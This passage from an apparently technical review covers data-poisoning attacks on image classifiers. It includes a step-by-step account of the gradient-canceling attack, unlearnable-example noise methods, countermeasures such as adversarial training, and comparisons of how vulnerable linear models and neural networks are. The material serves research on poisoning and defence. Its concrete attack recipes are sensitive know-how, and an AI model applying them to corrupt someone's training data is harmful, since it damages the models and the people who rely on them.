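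In an experiment on the three points, Lu and colleagues gave an attacker with ε = 0.52 the target 2w\*. The attack never cancelled the gradient. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 0.51, and the same attack succeeded immediately. Shrinking the target also helped on real data. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, halving the target's weights reduced its calculated τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and increased the accuracy drop at ε = 3% from 22.97 to 44.11 points. The drops for two neural networks also increased.

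The formula implies that an attacker could reach an extremely harmful linear model with almost no poison by making its weights small enough, provided the poisoned inputs can grow as the weights shrink. They have to grow because the poison pulls hardest when t is near 1.28. If the inputs have a maximum size, shrinking the weights eventually stops helping, since the poison's pull weakens as fast as that of the clean data.

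The three-point example has a hidden limit of this kind. Lu and colleagues say that any amount of poison can reach half of w\*, but their construction changes the constant term's input, which is 1 for every example in an ordinary model. If that input stays at 1, matching the target model's lower confidence takes about 0.41 of a negative point, or ε ≈ 14%.

### Why least squares has no threshold

Least squares is easier to steer. In the game with ten numbers, the attacker needed two copies of −5 to pull the estimate to 0, but only because the attacker's numbers had to lie between −5 and 5. Without that limit, a single −10 would be enough. With 1,000 clean numbers averaging 1, a single −1,000 would also pull the estimate to 0.

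The pull of a poisoned number is proportional to its distance from the estimate, so a more distant point can always make up for a smaller budget. Lu and colleagues therefore find that any budget ε above zero is enough to reach any target in least-squares regression with unrestricted data, even if the learner penalises large weights. In logistic regression, by contrast, moving a poisoned point further out eventually weakens its outward pull.

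Statisticians already knew that one bad point can push a least-squares estimate arbitrarily far. The new result is that the attacker can also choose where the estimate ends up. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, the attack produced the same target model at every budget, but smaller budgets required poisoned points further from the clean data. Distant points would be easy to spot, and many real datasets have a natural range that excludes them.

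### What changes with many classes and with neural networks

With more than two classes, the gradients must cancel for every class's weights. Lu and colleagues derive a simple formula by checking only that they cancel in the direction that scales all the weights in proportion. The limit on the outward pull rises from W(1/e) for two classes to W((c − 1)/e) for c classes. For ten classes this is about 1.10, so the proven threshold is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives.

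The condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. The attack must fail below the threshold, and it can still fail above it if the gradients don't cancel for some of the weights.

For a neural network, the formula treats the last layer as a linear model whose inputs are the outputs of the layers before it. But the attacker also has to make the gradients for all the earlier layers cancel and find actual images that produce the right inputs to the last layer. The formula leaves out both requirements, so the attacker could need far more poisoned data than the proven threshold.

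Lu and colleagues nevertheless use the two-class τ for every model in their experiments, because they found it a better guide to how much poison the attack needed. The two-class τ is about four times the proven threshold for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 11 times for TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The published τ values for these datasets are therefore useful estimates, but they do not prove that an attack with less poison must fail.

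One of the paper's results shows the difference between the two-class and ten-class formulas. Total gradient descent ascent with ε = 100% lowered the accuracy of ten-class logistic regression on MNIST by 8.97 points. When Lu and colleagues took the resulting weights as a target, the two-class formula gave τ = 2.33, more than twice the poison that had produced them. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is less than the attack used and therefore consistent with its result.

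### Gradient canceling

The attack that Lu and colleagues built on this theory tries to solve the reachability equation directly. They call it gradient canceling, and it works as follows:

1. Compute g(μ), the average clean gradient at the target parameters. This is necessary only once.
2. Take a random sample of clean images, with their correct labels, as the initial poison.
3. Compute the poison's average gradient at the target parameters, multiply it by ε and add g(μ).
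4. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images to make the squared length of this sum smaller.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 1,000 rounds in the paper's experiments.

In the number game with a target of 0, the ten clean numbers contribute a gradient of −20 in total, and each poisoned number x contributes −2x. An attacker with two numbers can start them both at 1 and lower them to −5, where the total gradient is zero. An attacker with only one number also stops at −5, but the total gradient there is −10, which shows that the attacker cannot reach the target.

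The weights stay at the target, so the attacker doesn't need to simulate a learner, differentiate through training steps or invert a matrix. Each round takes about as much computation as computing an ordinary gradient. The disadvantage is that the procedure doesn't check where training will end, so the experimenters find out only when they train a new model on the finished data.

The attack refines the KKT attack. Its main improvements are that it works with any differentiable loss and starts from much more harmful targets. Earlier researchers mostly obtained their targets by training on wrongly labelled data, which does little damage to neural networks. Lu and colleagues use parameter corruption instead.

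Moving the weights further from the clean model makes the target more harmful but usually also raises τ. Lu and colleagues prepare several targets at different distances, discard those whose τ is too high for the budget, and run the attack on the rest. Among the targets for which the attack removes most of the gradient, they choose the one with the largest accuracy drop on the validation set.

### How gradient matching differs

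The name is easily confused with that of gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.) uses to make a network misclassify one chosen image. That attack starts with a network trained on clean data. It computes the gradient that would train this network to give the chosen image the wrong label, then slightly alters some training images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. A network trained on the altered images also learns the wrong label if the two directions stay close enough during training. On ImageNet, altering 0.1% of the images was enough.

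Gradient matching is therefore meant to control the direction in which training moves, using gradients computed at the weights of a clean model. Gradient canceling uses gradients computed at the weights of a harmful model and is meant to control where training stops. Geiping matches only the direction of the gradient because its length varies too much during training. In gradient canceling, the length matters as much as the direction, because a poisoned gradient that is too short can't cancel the clean one.

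An attacker can use gradient matching to lower overall accuracy by replacing the gradient for the chosen image with the gradient of a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is high when the model is right. Lu and colleagues object that the reversed loss may produce gradients very different in size from those of the learner's loss, and that training is not guaranteed to end at a particular model. In their regression test, gradient matching led to a different model at each budget.

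They also say that gradient matching assumes an attacker who alters the whole training set. This is true of a 2021 attack by Fowl and colleagues, which used gradient matching to make data unlearnable, but Geiping usually altered less than 1% of the data.

### Does the threshold predict success?

The clearest test used an artificial dataset based on the logical OR function. The dataset has four points, each repeated 50 times with a little noise, and logistic regression trained on clean data classifies them all correctly. Lu and colleagues chose a range of target parameters that misclassify every point and ran gradient canceling with different budgets ε. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when ε was at least τ, and not otherwise.

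The results were similar for artificial data with ten features and for the 1s and 7s of MNIST. Once ε passed τ, poisoning did about as much damage as writing the target weights into the model directly. But with more input dimensions, ε had to exceed τ by a larger margin. Lu and colleagues attribute this to poison being harder to find as the dimension grows.

On all ten MNIST digits, gradient canceling failed to fully cancel the gradient whenever ε was below the two-class τ. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, but it is weak evidence for ten classes. The attack might fail because the target is unreachable or because the search got stuck. The search certainly missed available poison at ε = 100%, where it lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points and could not reproduce the 8.97-point drop that total gradient descent ascent had achieved with the same budget.

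### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet. Before poisoning, their accuracies were 94.95% and 66.65%.

| Dataset | Attack | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total gradient descent ascent | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
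| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| TinyImageNet | Gradient canceling | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |
| TinyImageNet | Total gradient descent ascent | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |
| TinyImageNet | Gradient matching | 5.53 | 7.72 | 10.85 |

At ε = 3%, gradient canceling lowered accuracy more than twice as much as either of the other attacks, and the drop was over four times ε on both datasets. This is good evidence that earlier attacks used poorly chosen poison. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at ε = 100%, total gradient descent ascent did almost as well on CIFAR-10.

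The target models lost 21.69 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 24.77 on TinyImageNet. Their two-class thresholds were 129% and 108%. When Lu and colleagues raised ε to these levels, the drops reached 19.98 and 22.79 points, so poisoning lowered accuracy almost as much as editing the weights did. However, at these levels the attacker supplies more than half of the training set.

The main MNIST results come from poisoned images whose pixel values can lie outside the range of real ones. When Lu and colleagues forced the values back into range, the small convolutional network's accuracy drop at ε = 3% shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points. They report no such test for the two larger datasets. Restricting pixel values may also help explain why gradient canceling lowered accuracy so little in Engstrom and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, although their network and budget were different. The 13.73 points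 in the table therefore probably overstate what an attacker with ordinary image files could do.

Letting the attacker replace clean images, as Engstrom and colleagues did, seems to matter little for gradient canceling. On MNIST, removing a random 3% of the clean images to make room for the poison increased the drops in accuracy by at most 0.25 points. Removing the most useful images might do more damage, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

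### Doing harm below the threshold

At ε = 3%, the attacker had about one-fortieth of the poison that the two-class threshold required on CIFAR-10, yet caused 63% of the accuracy drop that the target weights would have caused. This does not contradict the theory, because τ is the amount needed to reach one particular set of weights exactly. In the number game, the lone attacker missed the target of 0 but still moved the estimate from 1 to 5/11. An attack on a network can likewise miss its target weights and still leave the learner with weights that lower its accuracy.

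The attacker can also choose a different target. A scaled-down version of the same model may have a lower τ and make identical predictions, and a somewhat less harmful model may be much easier to reach. Some attacks, such as total gradient descent ascent, have no target model and instead search for whatever damage they can do.

For this reason, a learner can't use τ to work out how much accuracy it could lose. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Lu (2025) presents the threshold as a measure of the "fundamental limits" of data poisoning. The threshold limits which models an attacker can produce, but to bound the damage, one would need to find the lowest threshold among all models that lose, say, 20 points of accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that searching such a large set may not be computationally feasible.

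### What the attacker has to know

Gradient canceling assumes a training-only attacker. The attacker needs the clean training data to compute g(μ), and the learner's exact architecture and loss function to choose the target. An attacker with similar data could estimate g(μ), but the poison would then cancel a somewhat inaccurate gradient, and Lu and colleagues don't measure how much damage the attack would still do.

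The learner's starting weights also add uncertainty. Lu and colleagues trained the final models with the same random seed for every attack, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much a network's accuracy drop would vary with different starting weights.

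## What happens when every training example can be altered?

Gradient canceling and most other attacks on neural networks add poisoned images to a clean training set, so the learner still trains on the clean images. If the attacker can instead alter every image, the poisoned share λ is 100%. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples, because a model can fit them almost perfectly and still fail on clean images.

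The attacker's objective stays the same, but the clean training set disappears from the learner's problem:

maximise L(D<sub>v</sub>, w\*) over δ, where w\* ∈ argmin<sub>w</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(w; x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

Here δ<sub>i</sub> is the noise that the attacker adds to image x<sub>i</sub>. The label y<sub>i</sub> doesn't change, and no value in δ<sub>i</sub> may exceed a fixed bound, which papers usually write as ε (this ε is unrelated to the poisoning ratio). The usual bound is 8/255. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each one by at most 8, which people generally don't notice.

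### Data owners as attackers

Outsiders can rarely alter a whole dataset, but the people who publish it can, and most of this research is meant for them. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) aims to let people share selfies without helping a company train a face-recognition model. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) is meant for social media companies, which may want to protect their users' privacy and keep the commercial advantage of having the data to themselves.

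Huang and colleagues therefore call the data's owner, who alters it, the "defender". The owner is still the game's leader, because they can't revise the noise after publishing the data.

### Noise that makes training too easy

Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise lowers the learner's training loss instead of raising it. An image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the network has little reason to learn what the image really shows. The method works as follows:

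1. Train a source network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Adjust each image's noise in small steps that lower the network's loss, and cut back any value that exceeds the bound.
3. Repeat until the network makes very few errors on the altered images.

This procedure doesn't use the validation loss, so it doesn't solve the attacker's problem directly. It still lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 19.93%, where random guessing would give 10%. Using the same noise for every image in a class lowered it further, to 16.42%. Noise made for each image with ResNet-18 also lowered the accuracy of three other networks, to between 19% and 29%.

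### Noise that fools a finished model

Fowl and colleagues instead trained a network on clean data, fixed its weights, and adjusted every image in 250 small steps to raise the network's loss. The resulting error-maximising noise might make the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, while the photograph is still labelled "dog". A new network trained on such images learns to associate cat-like features with the label "dog".

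This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is below chance and suggests that the network learned something systematically wrong. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the fixed network's wrong answer, a model trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as one trained on clean images.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the basic method lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suspected that it pushed most images towards a few classes, which made the noise less useful for telling classes apart. They then pushed the images in each class towards a different wrong class, and accuracy fell to 1.45%.

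Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise made separately for each image, and found that it didn't stop the network from learning. They used 20 steps to make the noise, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. But Fowl and colleagues report that many different settings worked, so the number of steps may not explain the disagreement.

### Replacing the network with a formula

Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalisation attack, also from 2021, stays closer to the bi-level problem. It relies on a theoretical result about extremely wide networks. Each weight in such a network moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. With a squared-error loss, the result of training then has a formula, as it does for ridge regression. Leaving aside the effect of the starting weights, the trained network's prediction for an image x is

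f(x) = K(x, X′) K(X′, X′)⁻¹ y

X′ stands for the altered training images and y for their labels. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the prediction for another. The attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to the pixels without simulating training.

The formula is only an approximation for networks of ordinary width, and it is computationally demanding. With 50,000 training images, K(X′, X′) has 2.5 billion entries. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, credit the method as the first of its kind to work without knowledge of the learner's model, but their experiments show that several newer methods protect data better.

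### Does the game have an equilibrium?

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, treat the problem explicitly as a Stackelberg game and prove that it has an equilibrium. They make three assumptions:

- Each weight stays within a fixed range.
- Both players' losses change continuously with the weights and the images.
- The learner may end up with any weights whose training loss is within a small margin, η, of the lowest possible.

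The attacker judges each choice of noise by the least harmful model the learner could end up with, as in the pessimistic version of the game. The theorem guarantees that a best choice exists by this standard. The proof needs the margin η because there may be no best choice without it. For example, suppose that any nonzero noise makes the learner choose a harmful model, that weaker noise does more damage, and that zero noise leaves the harmful model tied with a harmless one. Without the margin, the attacker could always do better by weakening the noise, but would never reach a best choice.

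Liu and colleagues extend the result to a loss that counts correct answers. No other noise within the bound can guarantee a lower accuracy than the equilibrium noise does, but the theorem doesn't establish how low that accuracy is. Liu and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists when the learner uses adversarial training, a common countermeasure, and conclude that some attack can degrade such a learner. This doesn't follow, because even the attacker's best noise might do very little harm.

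Their algorithm trains a generator to produce the noise. It requires that ten more training steps would not lower the training loss. This condition is simpler than requiring that the learner has finished training, and it avoids second derivatives. However, the algorithm also moves the learner's weights in the direction the attacker prefers, which is closer to the optimistic version of the game than to the pessimistic one in the theorem.

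The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on data in which every example was altered, as measured in two papers. DeepConfuse is a 2019 method by Feng, Cai and Zhou that also trains a generator.

| Noise | Fowl and colleagues (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56 | 92.36 |
| Error-minimising | 19.85 | 10.16 |
| Error-maximising | 6.25 | 20.28 |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10 | 22.74 |
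| Game-based generator | – | 13.25 |

The two papers disagree about whether error-minimising or error-maximising noise is stronger, so the ranking probably depends on details of training. The game-based noise did not beat the simpler error-minimising noise, but its generator can process new images immediately. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 60% of the images and applied it to all of them, accuracy still fell to about 20%.

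Lu and colleagues also adapted total gradient descent ascent to this setting, using the zero-sum reduction. The attack lowered accuracy to 16.65% and took 1.8 hours, but they put no explicit bound on how much it could change the training examples, so comparing it with the other methods isn't fair.

### Why networks learn the noise

Invisible changes can have a large effect on an image classifier because it combines thousands of values. In the number game, an attacker who could move each of the ten clean numbers by at most 0.1 could move their average by at most 0.1. But suppose the attacker picks a random pattern of pluses and minuses for each class, and raises or lowers all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 to match its class's pattern. A linear model can use each class's pattern as its weights for that class. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the noise then adds about 96 to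 the weighted sum for the image's class. If brightness values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the photographs' own content typically makes this sum vary by only about 14. The model can therefore fit the training labels using the noise alone. Clean test images lack this noise, so a model that has learned only the noise can't classify them reliably.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that noise added to every training example works by giving networks a shortcut. Networks tend to learn whichever feature predicts the label most easily, and the noise is easier to learn than, for example, the shape of a dog. Yu and colleagues made effective noise without optimisation, using random patterns that a linear model can separate. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024), later work showed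 that consistently changing a single pixel can be enough.

The explanation that a network learns to predict labels from the noise fits class-wide noise best. When each image has its own noise, Huang, Ma and colleagues saw no explicit link between noise and label, and argued that the network ignores images whose loss is already low. The two explanations can overlap, since noise that lets a network predict the label also lowers the loss. Fowl and colleagues' relabelling test is harder to explain if the network ignores the altered images, because a network learned useful features from them once their labels matched the noise.

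### The effect of leaving some images clean

Huang, Ma and colleagues also altered only part of the CIFAR-10 training set. For comparison, they trained ResNet-18 on the remaining clean images alone. The table gives the accuracy with and without the altered images, for noise made separately for each image.

| Altered images (λ) | All images (%) | Clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 |
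| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – |

With 80% of the images altered, accuracy was still 86.85%. Altering the remaining 20% lowered it by another 67 points. The shortcut account explains this drop. The noise predicts the labels of the altered images but not those of the 10,000 clean ones. The loss on the clean images stays high until the network learns what the photographs show, which also helps it classify the test images.

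The last column shows that the altered images did no harm in the mixed sets. With 80% of the images altered, a learner that discarded them would have reached 84.30% accuracy, so including them raised accuracy by 2.55 points. The drop from 94.95% came from having fewer clean images.

Even this loss nearly disappears when the attacker adds noisy images to a complete clean set. Lu and colleagues tested this with error-minimising noise at ε = 3%, and the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell by 0.19 points, about the same as with label flips. These results show how much having some clean data helps neural networks resist poisoning.

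An owner who controls every example of one class can do more to stop a network from learning that class. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered only the bird images in the training set, the network failed to recognise most unaltered images of birds but still recognised the other classes.

### Countermeasures

Adversarial training is the best-known countermeasure. At each step, the learner finds the small change to each image that most raises the loss, and trains on the changed image. This keeps the network from relying on faint patterns. Huang, Ma and colleagues report that adversarial training restored accuracy to about 79% against error-minimising noise, while ordinary data augmentation, such as random changes to the training images, restored it to at most 58.51%.

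Fu and colleagues responded in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) with noise that minimises the loss of a learner who trains adversarially. Liu and colleagues adapted their own noise for the same purpose. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The radius is the largest change the learner makes to any colour value during adversarial training, and the last two kinds of noise were designed for a radius of 4/255.

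| Noise | Ordinary training (%) | Radius 2/255 (%) | Radius 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36 | 92.41 | 89.82 |
| Game-based | 13.25 | 22.55 | 76.96 |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.15 | 30.90 | 44.91 |
| Game-based, robust | 17.86 | 21.19 | 52.79 |

The robust noise still lowers accuracy a lot at 4/255, but much less than it does against ordinary training. Liu and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't converge well at larger radii. Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training and slightly lowers accuracy on clean data.

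Compression is an option that takes less computation. Saving an image as a JPEG, for example, discards fine detail and may remove much of the noise. Huang, Styborski and colleagues report that one compression method, Image Shortcut Squeezing, works about as well as adversarial training.

A learner can also try to restore the original images. If every image in a class carries the same noise, averaging the class blurs the images together but leaves the noise intact, so the learner can estimate and subtract it. This doesn't work when the noise is made separately for each image.

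Another option is self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from images without labels. It might, for instance, learn to match differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. Noise that predicts the label is then much less useful as a shortcut, and cropping and recolouring can destroy it. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found that most existing poisoning methods fail against self-supervised learning. One exception blurs the images in each class with that class's own random filter, but it still left accuracy at around 70% and visibly damaged the images.

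Their own method starts with the same blur, then computes a second filter for each class that removes as much of the blur as possible. The images look sharper, but traces of both filters still identify the class. They report that in their own tests it outperformed eight other methods in both supervised and self-supervised training, and against five countermeasures. A learner who knew about the method might find a better countermeasure.

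### Does the noise protect anyone?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, criticised this kind of protection for giving "a false sense of security". The order of moves in the game supports the criticism, because a leader benefits from moving first only if it can predict the follower's reply. The data owner, as leader, publishes the noise once, while a company can keep the images for years and train on them with methods that did not exist when the images were published. Noise from 2021 already fails against adversarial training.

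Huang, Ma and colleagues' results suggest that altered images contribute little to a model, even when the learner gets a good one from other people's clean images. An owner could therefore still stop their own data from being useful, even without damaging the model, but only if the learner trains in the ordinary way. A network that reaches 79% accuracy after adversarial training on altered images alone has clearly learned from them.

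Their experiment on faces shows another limit. They altered the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also included 10,525 others. The trained model recognised the 50 people in only 16% of their clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other people's pictures. A company with one labelled photograph of a protected person might therefore still find that person in other photographs.

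More recent work also considers owners who want to let some people use the data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a company that publishes altered dashcam footage and gives approved researchers a secret key. The key is a list of numbers, one for each value in an image. The researchers multiply each value by the matching number in the key and add up the results. A high total reveals a hidden watermark that marks the image as altered, and the researchers can then use the company's software to remove the noise. This prevents honest users from training on altered data by mistake. It gives less protection against unauthorised users, who don't need the key if adversarial training or compression counters the noise well enough.

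## Are neural networks harder to poison than linear models, and why?

In his doctoral thesis, Lu describes neural networks as much more robust than linear models to attacks that lower accuracy. He also writes that researchers in 2022 generally considered such attacks harmless to deep networks, and that this conclusion may have been premature. Both views can be true, because a network could be harder to poison than a linear model and still be fairly easy to poison. Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers by Lu, Kamath and Yu, who attacked logistic regression and two neural networks on the same dataset, MNIST.

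### The accuracy drops on MNIST

The table gives the drops in accuracy at ε = 3%, in percentage points. The first five rows come from Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper, and the last two from their 2023 paper. Improved min-max is Koh and colleagues' revision of the min-max attack. It requires each poisoned point to have a low loss under a harmful target model.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
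|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Gradient matching | 3.33 | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| Gradient canceling | 22.97 | 6.10 | 9.55 |

Logistic regression lost the most accuracy in every row. The differences in the total gradient descent ascent row are unlikely to be due to chance, because the drops had standard deviations of only 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 points over three runs. Lu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that neural networks are generally more robust than linear models, and that the convolutional network is especially robust. But gradient canceling, a later attack, did more damage to the convolutional network than to the other neural network.

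Lu's thesis also states that the networks' accuracy consistently fell by less than the attacker's budget. This is true for total gradient descent ascent on MNIST, but it is also true of logistic regression, which lost 2.79 points at ε = 3%. It is false on CIFAR-10, where both networks lost more than 3 points to the same attack.

### Counting errors as a multiple

A drop in percentage points doesn't account for how accurate the model was before the attack. Without poison, logistic regression gets 92.35% of the test images right, so its error rate is 7.65%. Total gradient descent ascent raises that by 2.79 points to 10.44%, which is 1.36 times the original rate. The error rate of the three-layer network rises from 1.96% to 3.46%, a factor of 1.77, and that of the convolutional network rises from 0.87% to 1.98%, a factor of 2.28.

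The next table gives the number of errors on the 10,000 test images at ε = 3%.

| Model | Clean | After total gradient descent ascent | Multiple | After gradient canceling | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 765 | 1,044 | 1.4 | 3,062 | 4.0 |
| Three-layer network | 196 | 346 | 1.8 | 806 | 4.1 |
| Convolutional network | 87 | 198 | 2.3 | 1,042 | 12.0 |

By this measure, the convolutional network is the most vulnerable model and logistic regression the least. A company that employs people to correct a digit reader's mistakes would need more than twice as many after the attack on the convolutional network, but only about a third more after the attack on logistic regression. But expressing the increase in errors as a multiple makes small changes look large when a model is very accurate. For example, if a model makes one error in 10,000 images, a second error doubles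 its error rate.

Comparing the accuracies themselves is more practical. After total gradient descent ascent, the convolutional network scored 98.02%, almost the same as the clean three-layer network's 98.04%, so the poison had cancelled the benefit of the better architecture. After gradient canceling, both networks scored below the 92.35% of clean logistic regression, at 91.94% and 89.58%, but the attacker had used pixel values that no real image contains. With valid pixels, the networks scored 94.79% and 93.26%, while poisoned logistic regression scored 81.07%, so a learner who expected this attack would still do better with a network.

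By both measures, random label flips harmed the networks less than logistic regression. The flips multiplied the errors of logistic regression by 1.20, and those of the networks by 1.03 and 1.01. Against optimised poison, whether the networks have an advantage depends on which measure is used.

### Gradient canceling had different targets

The results in the last row of the first table are hard to compare across models because the attacks had different targets. Gradient canceling tries to move a model towards chosen target parameters, and Lu and colleagues chose far more harmful ones for logistic regression. Writing the target parameters directly into the model lowered accuracy by 70.87 points for logistic regression, 20.03 for the three-layer network and 24.78 for the convolutional network.

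The difference arose because they moved the logistic regression weights twice as far from the clean model as the networks' weights, by a relative distance of 1 instead of 0.5. They say they needed the larger distance to get a meaningful accuracy drop and threshold. At a distance of 0.5, the target for logistic regression would have lowered accuracy by 22.55 points, close to the drops for the networks' targets, but they report no poisoning results for it.

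One rough correction is to divide each accuracy drop by the damage that the target itself would have done.

| ε | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32% | 30% | 39% |
| 10% | 90% | 49% | 81% |
| 100% | 95% | 60% | 96% |

At ε = 3%, poisoning did roughly a third of the damage that the target would have done to each model. With more poison, the three-layer network was clearly more resistant than the convolutional network and logistic regression, which were about equally vulnerable. The correction may still favour logistic regression, because a milder target might have been easier to reach.

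Lu and colleagues used a second set of targets, taken from models that total gradient descent ascent had poisoned at ε = 100%. These targets differ much less in how harmful they are.

| Model | Damage from the target (points) | Two-class τ | Drop at ε = 3% | Drop at ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.97 | 233% | 2.66 | 5.53 |
| Three-layer network | 5.49 | 95% | 1.39 | 4.99 |
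| Convolutional network | 4.76 | 49% | 0.98 | 4.68 |

At ε = 100%, the difference in accuracy loss between logistic regression and the convolutional network shrank to less than one percentage point. Gradient canceling caused almost all of the accuracy loss that its target parameters would have caused in the two networks, but only 62% of it in logistic regression. At ε = 3%, logistic regression still lost the most accuracy.

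The poisoning thresholds don't rank the model types consistently. For the first set of targets, the two-class formula gave a threshold τ of 115% for logistic regression, 248% for the three-layer network and 98% for the convolutional network. For the second set, logistic regression had the highest threshold by far. The formula gives only an estimate for these ten-class models, but the change in ranking shows how much that estimate depends on the target.

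The formula uses the target weights, the gradient from the clean data and the number of classes, and has no term for depth or width either. The learner's loss function can matter more than the architecture, even among linear models. With least squares, an attacker who can use any input values can steer a linear model to any target with any budget. At the opposite extreme, Lu and colleagues construct a loss that is zero for every correctly classified example. Examples that the target gets right then have no pull on the weights, and those it gets wrong can only pull them towards zero. If the clean data also pull the weights towards zero, poison can't cancel that pull, so no amount of it will make training end at that target. This loss would be a poor choice in practice, but it shows that linear models are not vulnerable simply because they are linear.

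### The same poison on different models

In the comparisons so far, the attacker made separate poison for each model. A transfer experiment removes this difference by training several models on the same poisoned points. Lu and colleagues ran one on MNIST with total gradient descent ascent, and the table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Poison made against | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
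|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The last row is the best evidence in either paper that networks resist optimised poison better. All three models trained on the same poison, which the attacker had designed for the convolutional network, and yet logistic regression lost almost three times as much accuracy. (As a multiple of clean errors, the order is again the reverse.)

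The middle row gives the opposite result. Poison made against the three-layer network caused logistic regression to misclassify only 13 more test images, compared with 62 for the convolutional network. Logistic regression was the most robust model here by either measure, so a model can be very sensitive to one set of poisoned points and almost unaffected by another.

Poison made against the convolutional network harmed all three models, while poison made against logistic regression or the three-layer network mainly harmed the model it was made for. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The convolutional network may rely on features of the digits that the other models also use, while the other two sets of poison may exploit peculiarities of a single model. An attacker who doesn't know the learner's architecture could assume a convolutional network and do nearly as much damage to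 the three-layer network as an attacker who does know, and more damage to logistic regression.

### Were the attacks on networks too weak?

An accuracy drop measures the damage from one attack, and a better attack might do more. If attackers are worse at finding effective poison for neural networks than for linear models, networks will look more robust than they are. Lu raises this possibility in the thesis, asking whether the attacks had little effect because the problem is inherently difficult or because the algorithms are limited.

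Before 2022, weak attack algorithms probably accounted for much of the gap between linear models and neural networks. Switching from improved min-max to total gradient descent ascent, which optimises better, left logistic regression's drop in accuracy at 2.79 points but raised the convolutional network's from 0.06 to 1.11 points. With back-gradient, the drop for logistic regression was 28 times that for the convolutional network, but with total gradient descent ascent it was only 2.5 times as large.

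Lu and colleagues say the success of gradient canceling confirms that earlier attacks were "under-optimized". But this was equally true of the earlier attacks on logistic regression. Gradient canceling lowered accuracy 8.2 times as much as total gradient descent ascent did for logistic regression, 4.1 times as much for the three-layer network and 8.6 times as much for the convolutional network. Logistic regression still lost 2.4 times as much accuracy as the convolutional network, almost the same ratio as before. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights, the accuracy drops increased to 44.11, 9.29 and 12.03 points, and that ratio rose to 3.7.

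Better attacks greatly narrowed the gap between neural networks and linear models up to 2022 but not afterwards, although the unequal targets make the later figures hard to interpret. The metagradient attack lowered a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.2 points, which suggests that more exact gradients could make attacks on networks still more damaging. They might do the same for attacks on linear models.

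Steinhardt and colleagues, and later Suya, Zhang and colleagues, calculated upper limits on the damage any attack could do to linear models. Lu and colleagues' two papers give no such limit for a neural network trained in the ordinary way. Without one, even a large difference between the published drops in accuracy can't prove that the best possible attack would do less damage to a neural network than to a linear model.

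### Fitting the poison without changing other predictions

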